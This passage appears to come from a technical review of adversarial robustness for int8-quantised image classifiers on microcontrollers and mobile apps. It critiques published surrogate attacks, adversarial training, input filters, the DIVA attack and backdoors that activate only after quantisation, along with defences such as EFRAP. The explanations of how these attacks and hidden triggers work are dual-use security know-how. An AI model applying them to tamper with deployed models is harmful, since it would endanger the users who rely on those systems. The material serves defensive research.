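The attack is practical if the attacker has enough time with the device. Huckelberry and colleagues timed 1,000 queries on each of three boards and estimated that 50,000 queries to the CIFAR-10 model would take between half an hour and 3.4 hours. By their figures, Square's L∞ attack uses about 1,000 queries per image, so the surrogate saves queries only if the attacker wants more than about 50 adversarial images.

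The surrogates agreed with the int8 CIFAR-10 model on about 83% of inputs. This doesn't show that they had learned anything peculiar to that model, because it was 84.3% accurate, and a surrogate that always gave the correct answer would have agreed with it slightly more often. Huckelberry and colleagues take the agreement as a sign that the surrogates had learned the model's decision boundaries, but the surrogates may only have become good CIFAR-10 classifiers, and adversarial examples often transfer between those.

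The queries also came from each dataset's training set. A real attacker would probably have to collect similar photographs, and a surrogate trained on those might be worse.

The attack did less damage on Visual Wake Words, where the surrogates were only 70% to 72% accurate, compared with 85.6% for the target. The surrogates' low accuracy is a more likely reason than the one Huckelberry and colleagues suggest, which is that a model with two classes has a simpler boundary that is harder to cross. Costa and Pinto's int8 person detector also has two classes, and AutoAttack's transferred examples fooled it almost every time.

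### Is the weakness specific to int8?

Huckelberry and colleagues conclude that their attack exploits a weakness specific to quantised hardware. They point out that, on CIFAR-10, it beat the direct score-based attacks against the int8 model but did worse than them against the float32 model. PGD on the surrogate lowered the int8 model's accuracy by 47.3 points, while the best score-based attack, Square's L2 version, lowered it by 19.7. Against the float32 model, the surrogate attack lowered accuracy by 44.6 points and Square's L∞ version lowered it by 82.2.

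Huckelberry and colleagues' results contradict this conclusion. If the attack exploited a flaw in int8, it should do clearly more damage to the int8 model. Instead, the surrogate attack worked almost equally well on the int8 and float32 models, with a difference of 2.2 points for PGD on CIFAR-10. On Visual Wake Words, the int8 model did slightly better under PGD and slightly worse under FGSM. With only 1,000 images, differences this small could easily be due to chance. Huckelberry and colleagues also note that the two models' accuracy curves for CIFAR-10 largely overlap.

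The surrogate attack compared well with ZOO and Square on int8 only because gradient masking, which did not affect them on float32, made those two attacks much weaker. The results therefore support a different point that Huckelberry and colleagues also make, that conventional attacks can make an int8 model look more robust than it is. The results also suggest that int8 added no protection against the surrogate attack.

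The comparison has further problems because Huckelberry and colleagues took all the figures for other attacks from Costa and Pinto, who had trained their own models and used different budgets. Square's L∞ attack, for example, had about half the budget of the surrogate attack.

The comparison also leaves out Costa and Pinto's transfer results, which were much stronger. Adversarial examples that AutoAttack generated on the float32 network cut the int8 ResNet-8's accuracy to 9.8% with a budget of about 1/255, compared with 38.0% for the surrogate attack at 8/255. The stronger attack requires the float32 network, which a developer would have but an outsider might not. A developer who tests only with a surrogate trained on the device's outputs may therefore greatly overestimate the model's robustness.

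### Attacks on models from published apps

Researchers have tried these methods on real Android apps. Many developers start from a public network and retrain only part of it, so an attacker can use the public network as the surrogate. *Robustness of on-device Models* compared 85 distinct TensorFlow Lite models from apps with the public models on TensorFlow Hub, and found that 43 were more than 80% similar in structure to a public model.

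The study then tried 11 attacks on ten of the app models, with ten images for each. On average, the attacks succeeded on 23% of the images when the surrogate was the public model most like the target, and on 7% when it was a random one. The attacks worked better the more closely the app's model resembled the public one. A skin-cancer classifier that was 98% similar to its public model had the highest average success rate, at 57%.

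Ten images per model is very few, and some of the apparent successes may be ordinary errors. With a random surrogate, ten of the 11 attacks on the skin-cancer model had a success rate of exactly 30%, and all 11 attacks on a model that recognises Pokémon had a rate of exactly 20%. The skin-cancer model may have misclassified three of its images, and the Pokémon model two, even without an attack.

Huang and Chen (2022), in *Smart App Attack*, refined the idea by training a surrogate that copied how the developer had adapted the public network. They successfully attacked 38 of 53 apps. This result can't be compared with the 23% above, which is a share of images rather than apps.

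Other researchers trained surrogate models on an app's outputs, much as Huckelberry and colleagues did with their boards. According to *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of this research, one such attack had an average success rate of 66.6% across ten apps.

An attacker who extracts the model also has to prepare its inputs the way the app does. *NeuroDeX* cites DeMistify, a tool that reuses the app's own code for this and got 82.73% of models to run. TIM, a newer tool that Huang and colleagues describe in their survey, reconstructs the input and output code and rebuilds the model to support gradients. The 2026 review reports that 47% of the commercial apps tested with TIM were potentially vulnerable.

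Zhou and colleagues compared a rebuilt model with a public surrogate on nine classifiers from apps and TensorFlow Hub. They retrained each public surrogate for the target's task before the attack. The table shows how often PGD changed a correct answer on four of the nine classifiers, for three L2 budgets.

| Classifier | REOM copy, 0.01 | REOM copy, 0.1 | REOM copy, 1.0 | Public surrogate, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
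| ImageNet objects | 89.0% | 96.1% | 99.7% | 10.2% |
| Plants | 72.3% | 80.4% | 99.9% | 41.4% |
| Skin cancer | 1.9% | 20.6% | 100.0% | 3.0% |
| Sign language | 0.6% | 31.1% | 100.0% | 12.4% |

At the largest budget, attacks on the REOM copies succeeded on more than 96% of images for all nine classifiers, while attacks on the public surrogates stayed below 42%. Zhou and colleagues emphasise their most favourable result, on ImageNet, where the copy was far more effective than the surrogate even with a budget 100 times smaller. At a budget of 0.01, however, the attack on the copy succeeded on less than 3% of images for four of the nine classifiers.

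The smallest budget may also be too small for a real camera. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L2 length of 0.01 is enough to change only six of the 150,528 values in a 224×224 colour image by one 8-bit step each. Such a change seems very unlikely to fool an ImageNet classifier on 89% of images. More likely, the attack made tiny fractional changes to many values, which an 8-bit image can't store, or the budget uses a different pixel scale. Zhou and colleagues also list their results by app instead of number format, so we can't tell from the table whether quantised models were harder to fool than float32 ones.

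## Training for robustness before and during quantisation

Converting a network to int8 gives it little protection against attacks that use gradients from a similar network, so it needs another defence. The standard one is adversarial training, in which the training program generates adversarial examples as it runs and trains the network on them.

### The minimax problem and its cost

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ with the lowest average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss after an attacker has done its worst to each image:

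min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the perturbation, and E is the average over the training images x and their labels y. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the training program approximates it with PGD. For each batch of images, it runs PGD against the current weights and then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. The next batch needs a new attack because the weights have changed.

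PGD-7 uses seven PGD steps, so each update takes seven backward passes to alter the images and one more to adjust the weights. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2024) put the extra computation at about seven times that of ordinary training. This all happens before deployment, so it doesn't make the converted model larger or slower.

Adversarial training also usually makes the network less accurate on unaltered images, because the network has to give the same label to every version of an image within the perturbation budget. The network can reduce its training loss by making PGD fail rather than by becoming robust, so the final test should include a different kind of attack.

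### Which step comes first

A developer can apply adversarial training before quantisation, during it, or both. Li and colleagues compared these options using a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. For post-training quantisation they used PWLQ, which has finer steps where values are most common, and for quantisation-aware training they used PACT, which learns where to clip each activation. Both PWLQ and PACT differ from LiteRT's own methods.

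Each cell in the table gives ordinary accuracy followed by accuracy under PGD at 8/255. In the QAT rows, the 32-bit column gives results for the same retraining without rounding.

| Training and quantisation | 32 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, then PTQ | 92.15% / 0.00% | 91.98% / 0.00% | 87.91% / 0.02% |
| Adversarial training, then PTQ | 77.06% / 46.43% | 76.95% / 46.58% | 76.16% / 47.84% |
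| Adversarial training, then ordinary QAT | 90.93% / 0.00% | 90.48% / 0.03% | 88.95% / 0.10% |
| Adversarial training, then adversarial QAT | 77.46% / 46.34% | 77.41% / 47.36% | 76.18% / 48.48% |
| Adversarial QAT from random weights | 76.30% / 46.83% | 74.41% / 46.79% | 72.17% / 45.83% |
| Ordinary training, then adversarial QAT | 70.65% / 41.25% | 67.23% / 36.89% | 64.95% / 50.29% |

Post-training quantisation did not add or remove robustness. The ordinary model had none at any precision, while the adversarially trained model kept all of its robustness at 8 bits.

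Ordinary QAT destroyed the robustness of the same adversarially trained model. The retraining caused this rather than the rounding, because the 32-bit version's accuracy under attack also fell to 0.00% after the same 60 epochs (passes through the training data). The ordinary loss function does not reward robustness, so retraining removed it while raising ordinary accuracy by more than 13 points. A developer who looked only at ordinary accuracy would think the retraining had gone well.

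If a model needs QAT, the training program should keep generating adversarial examples, using the network with simulated rounding. At 8 bits this gave 47.36%, less than one percentage point above post-training quantisation, which needed no retraining. If conversion to int8 loses little accuracy, the simplest approach is to train the float32 network adversarially and then quantise it.

Gradient masking is unlikely to explain the main result. PGD fooled the ordinary 8-bit model on every image, so rounding did not block the attack there. Small differences between rows are less certain, because Li and colleagues tested these models only with PGD. The 4-bit figure of 50.29% is especially doubtful, since the same procedure gave 37.14% at 6 bits and no other row changes by more than about two points.

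*An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (Thorsteinsson, Henriksen and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern with a larger network, ResNet-18. After adversarial training and int8 post-training quantisation, the network had 85.64% ordinary accuracy and 58.08% accuracy under PGD. Ordinary fine-tuning, a short period of further training, raised ordinary accuracy to 90.75% but cut accuracy under PGD to 3.98%.

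### Cheaper ways to train

Thorsteinsson and colleagues also tested whether a developer could make an ordinary network robust after compressing it. They quantised a ResNet-18 to int8 using the scheme of Jacob and colleagues, which LiteRT also follows, and then fine-tuned it on adversarial examples. Accuracy under PGD at 8/255 rose from 0.09% to 60.03%, while accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 88.23% to 84.21%.

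Full adversarial training on CIFAR-10 took about 118 minutes, compared with 14 minutes for fine-tuning an uncompressed network and about 10 for a compressed one. Most of the time saved came from training for three epochs instead of 20, and relatively little from compression.

Pruning damaged robustness more than int8 quantisation did. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 had 35.31% accuracy under PGD after 80% of it was pruned, compared with 58.08% for the int8 version. Adversarial fine-tuning raised the pruned network's accuracy back to 57.13%.

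These PGD results may be too favourable. Thorsteinsson and colleagues tested larger networks with the two improved versions of PGD from AutoAttack and got much lower results. An int8 Wide ResNet that had gone through adversarial fine-tuning scored 20.77% on CIFAR-10, 4.09% on CIFAR-100 and 0.41% on Tiny ImageNet. The uncompressed, adversarially trained Wide ResNet scored 19.99% on CIFAR-10, so fine-tuning matched full adversarial training there, but full training had itself worked badly. They acknowledge that their adversarial training was not optimal on the two harder datasets.

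The gap between 60% and 21% doesn't prove that PGD's gradients were masked, because the networks differ as well as the attacks. But one result on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, does look wrong. A fine-tuned int8 network had 84.93% accuracy both with and without PGD, with identical standard deviations. Either PGD changed no labels or someone copied the figure into the wrong place. A Wide ResNet with the same treatment scored 11.25% under AutoAttack.

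Li and colleagues tried another shortcut, in which the quantised network learns to imitate an adversarially trained float32 network. The imitation stage needs no adversarial examples. Their 8-bit network reached 45.65% accuracy under PGD with 1% of the training data and 48.16% with all of it. Most of this robustness came from the starting weights, which were copied from the robust network and already gave 46.58% when simply quantised. The same method reached only 34.75% from random weights and 18.52% from an ordinary network's weights.

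### Why studies disagree about fewer bits

Some studies report that networks become more robust with fewer bits, and others report the opposite. Li and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in the starting weights, the use of adversarial training, and the strength of the attack.

In their experiments, PGD at 8/255 fooled the ordinary networks almost every time, so the number of bits made no difference. At 1/255, reducing activations to 2 bits raised accuracy under PGD by 33.47 points, while reducing only the weights to 2 bits raised it by 7.31. Testing only ordinary networks under weak attacks would therefore suggest that fewer bits help. The results for adversarial QAT from random weights suggest the opposite, since going from 8 bits to 4 lowered accuracy at 8/255 by about one point. Defensive Quantization also found that the effect depended on training, with fewer bits reducing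 robustness after ordinary training but not after training with its penalty.

This explains some of the disagreement, but the choice of attack probably matters too. The 33-point gain came from rounding activations very coarsely, which also blocked ZOO in the tests by Bernhard and colleagues. As a check, Li and colleagues ran AutoAttack, which they call a black-box attack, although three of its four component attacks use gradients.

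The trends at 8/255 are also small. Li and colleagues write that robustness falls with fewer bits when they quantise an adversarially trained model after training, but in their table it rises slightly, from 46.43% at 32 bits to 47.84% at 4. This could be because the attack is slightly less effective on the coarser networks, which they could have checked by running the 32-bit network's adversarial examples through the 4-bit network. The 1.4-point rise is small next to the 46 points that adversarial training added.

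Song and colleagues are more pessimistic about combining adversarial training with low-precision weights. They quantised the weights of several networks to a few bits and found that adversarially trained networks lost accuracy faster than ordinary ones. They argue that adversarial training reshapes the class boundaries to resist changes in the input but does not protect them from changes in the weights.

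To measure the second effect, they use the largest factor by which a layer's weight errors ΔW can multiply an input:

‖ΔW‖ = max ‖ΔW·z‖ over all inputs z of length 1

A factor above 1 means that the rounding errors alone can produce an output longer than the input.

This doesn't contradict the 8-bit results, because Song and colleagues concentrate on 3-bit weights and the comparison concerns accuracy on unaltered images, not under attack. At 4 bits, the adversarially trained ResNet-20 in the table above lost only 0.9 points of accuracy on unaltered images, while the ordinarily trained one lost 4.2. PWLQ, which was designed for low precision, may have helped. Post-training quantisation failed for both networks at 2 bits.

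Song and colleagues propose retraining on examples that widen the margin between images and class boundaries. This retraining made their networks more tolerant of coarse weights. They combine it with a nonlinear mapping of the trained weights, which they describe as gradient masking. An attacker could get around the mapping by using gradients from a copy of the network without it, so white-box results that include the mapping are weak evidence of robustness.

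### Trained defences on microcontroller models

Costa and Pinto tested defences on the three small image classifiers they had attacked. They retrained each float32 network and then quantised it by TFLite Micro's rules, which is the order that worked for Li and colleagues. Besides PGD training, they tried three other methods:

- Defensive distillation trains a second network on the first one's softened class probabilities.
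- Ensemble adversarial training uses adversarial examples made on other networks, which saves the cost of attacking the current one at every step.
- Sinkhorn adversarial training also uses PGD, but its loss measures how far apart the network's representations of the original and altered images are.

Conversion to int8 changed ordinary accuracy by less than half a point in every case for which they give both figures. The retraining itself was more expensive:

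| Float32 model | No defence | Distillation | PGD training | Ensemble training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.3% | 82.9% | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Visual Wake Words | 91.3% | 82.9% | 78.7% | 74.9% |
| Coffee plants | 97.0% | 95.3% | 95.9% | 97.4% |

PGD training lowered the person detector's accuracy by 12.6 percentage points, so the detector would misjudge about 13 more images in every hundred. That is a large drop for a two-class task, where guessing already gives about 50% accuracy. The coffee model lost only about one point.

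The next table shows how much the int8 models gained from PGD training. Costa and Pinto generated the adversarial examples for each int8 model, with or without PGD training, on the matching float32 network.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, before and after | Visual Wake Words, before and after | Coffee, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 9.8% → 73.2% | 2.2% → 81.4% | 9.5% → 76.9% |
| C&W, L∞ | 5.6% → 18.0% | 3.3% → 42.6% | 3.3% → 29.5% |
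| DeepFool | 78.4% → 43.4% | 69.9% → 43.6% | 40.6% → 25.9% |

The defence appears strong in the AutoAttack row, where the attack's budget was only about 1/255. C&W has no fixed budget, so it still turned most of the models' correct answers into wrong ones on CIFAR-10 and the coffee images, though the defence forced it to make larger changes. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 length of these changes rose from 0.26 to 0.66. A length of 0.66 is about three pixel levels per value if the change is spread evenly.

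PGD training seems to make the network less robust to DeepFool, probably because rounding had removed many of the tiny changes DeepFool made to images when attacking the undefended network. After PGD training, DeepFool had to change the CIFAR-10 images about five times as much, and changes of that size survived the rounding.

The gradients in this table came from float32 networks, so int8 rounding can't have masked them. The int8 figures may still be too high, because Costa and Pinto did not attack a copy with simulated rounding. Any overestimate for AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 is probably small, because the defended float32 network scored 69.3%, close to the int8 model's 73.2%.

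Some models scored higher under attack than without one. For example, the defended int8 person detector scored 78.5% without an attack and 81.4% under AutoAttack. The attack tests probably used a smaller sample of images, so differences of a few points mean little.

The direct attacks on the int8 models are less reliable. Boundary Attack left the defended CIFAR-10 model at 79.5% accuracy despite changing the images by an average L2 distance of 3.42, whereas GeoDA reduced the same model's accuracy to 13.0%. Boundary Attack therefore appears to have failed, so its result is not evidence that the model is robust.

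Defensive distillation shows clearer signs of gradient masking. The distilled int8 CIFAR-10 model kept 65.7% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 5.0% under C&W, which changed the images by the same average amount as it did for the undefended network. Distillation had therefore hardly moved the class boundaries. During training, but not afterwards, it divides the inputs to softmax by a large number called the temperature. The deployed network's softmax outputs can then be so close to 0 or 1 that its gradient almost disappears, as happened in Gupta and Ajanthan's binary networks.

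Ensemble adversarial training gave no useful protection against AutoAttack, which reduced the int8 models' accuracy to 8.2%, 2.3% and 10.4%. The person detector also lost more ordinary accuracy with this method than with any other. Costa and Pinto suggest that stronger attacks during training would improve the method. They rate Sinkhorn training slightly above PGD training, with a similar loss of accuracy.

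They conclude that a defence that protects a float32 network also protects its integer versions. They count a defence as successful if accuracy drops less than 20 points from the original. For PGD training, the AutoAttack results support the conclusion at a very small budget, and Li and colleagues' experiments support it at 8/255, although with a different quantisation method.

### Filters in front of the model

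A developer can also leave the network unchanged and clean its input. Feature Squeezing reduces the number of colour levels and smooths each pixel with its neighbours. Pixel Defend uses a second neural network to rebuild the image so that it looks more like the training data.

Only Feature Squeezing fits the chips that Costa and Pinto studied. It reduces the image's colour levels, which can be as simple as shifting bits, and smooths the image, which takes more computation. They therefore recommend a microcontroller with signal-processing instructions or floating-point hardware. Pixel Defend's network has more than two million parameters, too many for a typical microcontroller, and it grows with image size. Costa and Pinto could test it only on CIFAR-10.

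| int8 model and filter | AutoAttack | C&W, L∞ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Feature Squeezing | 70.6% | 71.4% |
| CIFAR-10, Pixel Defend | 55.2% | 58.6% |
| Visual Wake Words, Feature Squeezing | 95.3% | 93.7% |
| Coffee plants, Feature Squeezing | 14.4% | 15.2% |

These figures show only that the filters remove perturbations designed without the filters in mind, because Costa and Pinto reused the examples they had made against the undefended models. They explain that filters are known to cause gradient masking, so a new attack could give a false sense of security. Reusing old examples gives the same false sense of security, because an attacker who knows about the filter can include it in the attack.

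Suppose the filter keeps five bits per colour, which makes each step about 8.2 pixel levels. Pixel values of 100 and 102 both become 99, so the filter erases a change of two levels. But 103 becomes 107, so a change from 100 to 103 grows from three levels to about eight. An attacker can find such thresholds in the same way as for int8 rounding, by using the straight-through estimator for the colour reduction and ordinary gradients for the smoothing. Until someone tests the filters against this attack, how much they protect is unknown.

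With no attack, the float32 version of the person detector scored 97.0% with the filter and 91.3% without it. Blurring an image and removing colours is unlikely to add almost six points, so the two tests may have used different images.

Feature Squeezing barely helped the coffee model. Costa and Pinto think this is because attacks alter many more pixels in its larger images, leaving the filter few unaltered neighbouring pixels to use. They propose combining the filter with PGD or Sinkhorn training but did not test the combination.

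### Jacobian regularisation and ternary weights

A different way to train for robustness is to penalise the network for being sensitive to its input. The Jacobian J is a table of derivatives that gives the effect of each input value on each output. Jacobian regularisation adds the sum of its squared entries to the training loss:

loss = L(θ, x, y) + λ · ‖J(x)‖²

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the Jacobian is small everywhere between two inputs, their outputs must be close together. For the neuron with weights 0.50 and −0.80, the squared entries of the Jacobian sum to 0.89, so no change to the inputs can move the output by more than √0.89, or 0.94, times the change's L2 length. Changing each input by 8/255 gives an L2 length of 0.0444, so the output can move by at most 0.0419. The worst such change moves it by 0.0408.

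Ayaz, Zakariyya and colleagues (2023), a group led from the University of Glasgow, argue in *Improving Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks with Deeply Quantized Neural Networks* that quantised training provides this protection automatically. They used QKeras, a Google library for training networks with as little as one bit per number, to train a network with ternary weights, which take only three values. Training starts by rounding a randomly selected share of the weights, favouring those with small rounding errors, and increases the share until it may cover the whole network. The resulting network takes 410 KB, compared with 4,496 KB in float32.

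They state as a theorem that QKeras applies Jacobian regularisation in each layer, arguing that it computes the derivative of each layer's output with respect to its input during training. But backpropagation computes these derivatives for every network it trains, including their float32 baseline, which they describe as lacking the regularisation. A Jacobian regulariser has to penalise large derivatives, and the loss they list is ordinary cross-entropy with no such penalty. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect their network to be more robust.

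Their attack results don't establish it either. The table compares the ternary network with MLPerf Tiny's image classifier on CIFAR-10.

| Model | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Square | Boundary Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLPerf Tiny's ResNet | 85.0% | 65.6% | 64.1% | 65.5% | 82.9% |
| Ternary network | 80.6% | 80.8% | 80.8% | 73.6% | 83.8% |

The ternary network was slightly more accurate under FGSM and PGD than without an attack. Ayaz and colleagues attacked only 100 images and limited the sum of all pixel changes in each to 0.6. Spread evenly over a 32×32 greyscale image, that changes each pixel by about 0.15 of a pixel level, so the attack was extremely weak even if its gradients were sound.

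Square had the opposite setting, a budget that let it change each pixel by up to 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is enough to turn every picture into the same plain grey, and a classifier that gives them all the same label can be right about only one of the ten classes. Any network's true adversarial accuracy is therefore around 10% at most. Both networks scored far above that against Square, so the attack had failed on both.

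Zakariyya, Ayaz and colleagues (2025) attacked the full test sets in a follow-up, *Quantitative Analysis of Deeply Quantized Tiny Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Attacks*. The ternary network lost its advantage on CIFAR-10, where MLPerf Tiny's ResNet was generally more accurate with and without an attack. The ternary network still did better on spoken commands, and against FGSM, PGD and Square on house numbers.

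These tests were still weak. The main Square attack ran for only ten iterations. In a separate comparison, PGD took seven steps of 2/255, so it could move a pixel by at most 14/255 from its starting value, even though the listed budgets went up to 32/255. One version of the ternary network also used defensive distillation with a temperature of 50, which can hide gradients as described above.

The 2023 speech result also needs checking. FGSM, PGD, Square and Boundary Attack all reduced the accuracy of MLPerf Tiny's keyword model from 89.1% to about 15%, while the ternary network stayed above 94%. It is odd that four such different attacks gave almost the same figure. A fault in how the test prepared the altered audio for the keyword model could explain it.

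Their comparison of bit widths has similar problems. In the follow-up, the 8-bit version of their network scored 33.8% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, while the float32 version scored 75.2% and a plain ternary version scored 62.1%. Eight bits can represent ternary weights exactly, so the 8-bit training probably went wrong.

Zakariyya and colleagues also compare their network with QUANOS, Panda's 2020 method, which measures how strongly each layer reacts to adversarial noise and chooses that layer's number of bits accordingly. They report that their network did better than QUANOS under FGSM and PGD at every attack strength, but so did its float32 version, so ternary weights can't be the main reason. The QUANOS results also came from a different network, VGG-19.

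Choosing a bit width for each layer is of limited use with LiteRT on a microcontroller, where every layer usually uses int8. Stored as int8, the ternary network's 998,824 parameters would take about 1 MB instead of 410 KB. The same ternary method shrank a MobileNetV2 from 8,796 KB to 102 KB and lowered its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 88.6% to 85.2%, but Zakariyya and colleagues have not yet tested that version against attacks.

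## Inputs and models that misbehave only after conversion

A developer who tests only the float32 network can miss attacks that work only on the int8 version. An attacker can search for inputs on which the two versions disagree, or supply a float32 network whose harmful behaviour appears once someone quantises it.

### Inputs that fool only the int8 model

Companies may ship thousands of converted versions of one network, so they usually do their validation and debugging on the original. Hao, Awatramani and colleagues (2022), in *A Tale of Two Models*, designed an attack called DIVA that such a check would miss. It uses PGD, but replaces the usual loss with a difference between the two models, which it tries to make as large as possible:

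p_float(y) − c · p_int8(y)

Here p_float and p_int8 are the probabilities that the original and int8 models assign to the correct class y. The constant c, normally 1, sets the balance between fooling the int8 model and keeping the original correct. In one example, both models recognised a pineapple with at least 98.5% confidence. After the attack, the original still recognised it with 76.1% confidence, while the int8 model classified it as a cairn (a pile of stones) with 79.2% confidence.

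Hao and colleagues tested three ImageNet networks that they had quantised with TensorFlow's quantisation-aware training. They used 3,000 images that the models classified correctly and a budget of 8/255. The table gives the range across the three networks.

| Attack | int8 model wrong | int8 model wrong, original right |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on the int8 model | 98.4–98.7% | 30.2–50.9% |
| DIVA with both models | 95.1–97.0% | 92.3–97% |
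| DIVA with the int8 model and a surrogate original | not listed | 71.1–96.2% |
| DIVA with surrogates for both | not listed | 30.3–77.2% |

Even under PGD, which does not use the original model, that model often still gave the right answer. Under DIVA it did so almost every time, and DIVA fooled the int8 model only slightly less often than PGD did.

The third row is the most realistic, because an attacker can extract the int8 model from a device but may have no access to the server. However, Hao and colleagues built the original networks from public weights, and where they could, they also started their surrogates from public ImageNet weights. An attacker would probably do worse against a network trained from scratch.

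Quantisation-aware training may also have made the attack easier. Before any attack, one version was right and the other wrong on 6.3% to 8.1% of images, and Hao and colleagues noticed that longer retraining increased such differences. Post-training quantisation changes the weights less, so it might give DIVA fewer differences to exploit.

DIVA also worked against a TensorFlow Lite model that recognises 150 people. The original model was 99.4% accurate and the int8 version 99.0%, yet the attack succeeded on 98% of the images. Its gradients came from the model with simulated rounding.

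Adversarial training reduced DIVA's success rate to 12.8% with c = 5, although the attack worked better with c = 1.5. DIVA still fooled the int8 model on most images, leaving it with an accuracy of only 21.77%. In most of these cases it also fooled the original model, which a server check could at least detect.

### Backdoors that quantisation activates

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker builds into a network. The network works normally until its input contains a pattern the attacker chose, called the trigger, and then it gives the answer the attacker wants. Ordinary backdoors also work in float32, so a tester may find them before conversion.

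An attacker can use rounding to hide a backdoor until the network is converted. Weights of 10.8 and 11.2 grid steps both round to 11, so many different float32 networks convert to the same int8 network. Some of them may ignore the backdoor's trigger even though the int8 network responds to it.

Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (*Qu-ANTI-zation*, 2021) and Ma, Qiu and colleagues (*Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*, 2021) built such networks. Ma and colleagues used TensorFlow Lite's converter. The trigger was a small white square in the corner of a CIFAR-10 image, and the table shows how often it made the network output the attacker's label.

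| Study | Network | float32 | int8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | VGG16 | 29.3% | 30.8% |
| Hong and colleagues | ResNet18 | 11.3% | 99.2% |
| Hong and colleagues | MobileNetV2 | 9.2% | 96.6% |
| Ma and colleagues | VGG16 | 0.81% | 99.35% |
| Ma and colleagues | ResNet18 | 0.63% | 99.71% |
| Ma and colleagues | ResNet50 | 0.50% | 99.78% |

Hong and colleagues seem to count images that already belong to the attacker's class, about 10% of the test set, as successful attacks. This would mean that their float32 ResNet18 and MobileNetV2 hardly responded to the trigger. The attack on VGG16 worked at 4 bits but failed at 8.

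Ma and colleagues had no such failures. Across nine combinations of network and dataset, including handwritten digits and road signs, the trigger worked on at most 1.04% of images in float32 and at least 98.79% in int8. Accuracy on ordinary images did not reveal the backdoor. The int8 ResNet18 with the backdoor scored 93.47% on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.39% for one without it.

Quantisation can activate other faults too. Hong and colleagues made a ResNet18 whose accuracy fell from 93.2% in float32 to 10.0% in int8, no better than guessing. In another model, accuracy on a single class fell from 98.9% to zero while the other classes stayed above 90%. They also attempted to make the int8 ResNet18 misclassify one chosen image, and succeeded for nine of ten images. The same attack on an int8 MobileNetV2 worked for only one in ten.

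The attacker has to control the training of the float32 network, as a contractor or the publisher of a pretrained model might, and know roughly how the victim will quantise it. They don't need access to the victim's converter or calibration set. If the attack is a backdoor, someone must also get the trigger into the device's input.

### Testing the shipped file

Security tests should run on the .tflite file that will ship, because a network that passes them in float32 can still misbehave after conversion. Simple accuracy tests on the int8 model are enough to catch some of these attacks. Overall accuracy would expose the network that drops to 10%, and per-class accuracy would expose the one that fails on a single class.

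Developers already compare the int8 model with the original to find conversion errors, but this can expose a backdoor only if some test images contain the trigger. A tester could add patches of various shapes, colours and positions to the images and look for a sudden rise in disagreements between the two models. This might find a trigger such as a white square in the corner, but would probably miss an unusual one.

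The same comparison can catch DIVA if the server keeps a copy of each shipped int8 model and runs suspicious images through both versions. False alarms would be common, though. On 8.1% of ordinary photographs, either Hao and colleagues' ResNet50 or its int8 version was right, but not both.

Specialised backdoor detectors are unreliable on int8 models. Ma and colleagues tested four, and none correctly identified the dormant backdoor in the float32 networks. Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small pattern that pushes every image into the same class, flagged four of the nine int8 models. STRIP, which checks whether an input keeps its label under heavy distortion, could recognise images with the trigger in int8. The other two detectors failed in both formats. When they made a backdoor that responded to the trigger only on images from certain classes, all four detectors failed on the int8 version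 as well.

Rounding causes part of this problem, since it blocks the gradients that some detectors use to reconstruct a trigger. *TRGE* (2024) proposes estimating the gradients instead, much as attackers do with the straight-through estimator. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (Yang, Tsai and Yu, 2026) still treats detection after quantisation as a weak point, citing *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) as evidence that quantisation can suppress the signals detectors rely on while the backdoor keeps working.

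### Retraining and requantising

Ma and colleagues reported their attack to the TensorFlow Lite team, which confirmed that changes to TensorFlow Lite's implementation could not prevent it. The weakness comes from post-training quantisation in general.

Changing the converter's settings may not help either. Ma and colleagues' backdoor worked at least 99.38% of the time with dynamic range quantisation and with 16-bit activations, because both modes round the weights in the same way. The trigger also worked every time even when they used road signs as the calibration set for a CIFAR-10 network.

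Changing how the weights round is more effective. *Nearest is Not Dearest* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2024) proposes EFRAP, which rounds some weights up instead of down, or the reverse. It favours weights that lie far from their nearest grid point, and uses a small set of unlabelled images to keep each layer's output close to the original. The paper compares EFRAP with other defences on 8-bit ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The middle columns show how often the trigger still worked.

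| Defence | Hong and colleagues' backdoor | Ma and colleagues' backdoor | Ordinary accuracy, Ma and colleagues' network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.16% | 99.11% | 85.16% |
| Fine-tuning | 3.09% | 98.97% | 85.29% |
| NAD, another retraining method | 2.67% | 6.57% | 39.74% |
| OCS, which reduces outlier weights | 99.12% | 2.41% | 86.48% |
| EFRAP | 0.99% | 2.38% | 86.52% |

Fine-tuning removed Hong and colleagues' backdoor, but only when they retrained the whole network. In a related test, they retrained just the last layer of a sabotaged network for a new task, and its accuracy still collapsed after quantisation. Fine-tuning left Ma and colleagues' backdoor almost untouched. Their float32 network already classifies ordinary images well, so fine-tuning on such images may change its weights too little to alter how they round.

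EFRAP was the only defence in the table that worked against both backdoors without a large loss of accuracy. It took about seven minutes for a ResNet-18 on a desktop graphics card. Li and colleagues also tried an attack designed to survive reversed rounding, which succeeded only 1.74% of the time against EFRAP. A better-informed attacker might still get around it.

A developer could use EFRAP with LiteRT by writing the chosen grid values back into the float32 model before conversion. The converter would leave these values unchanged if it used the same scales.

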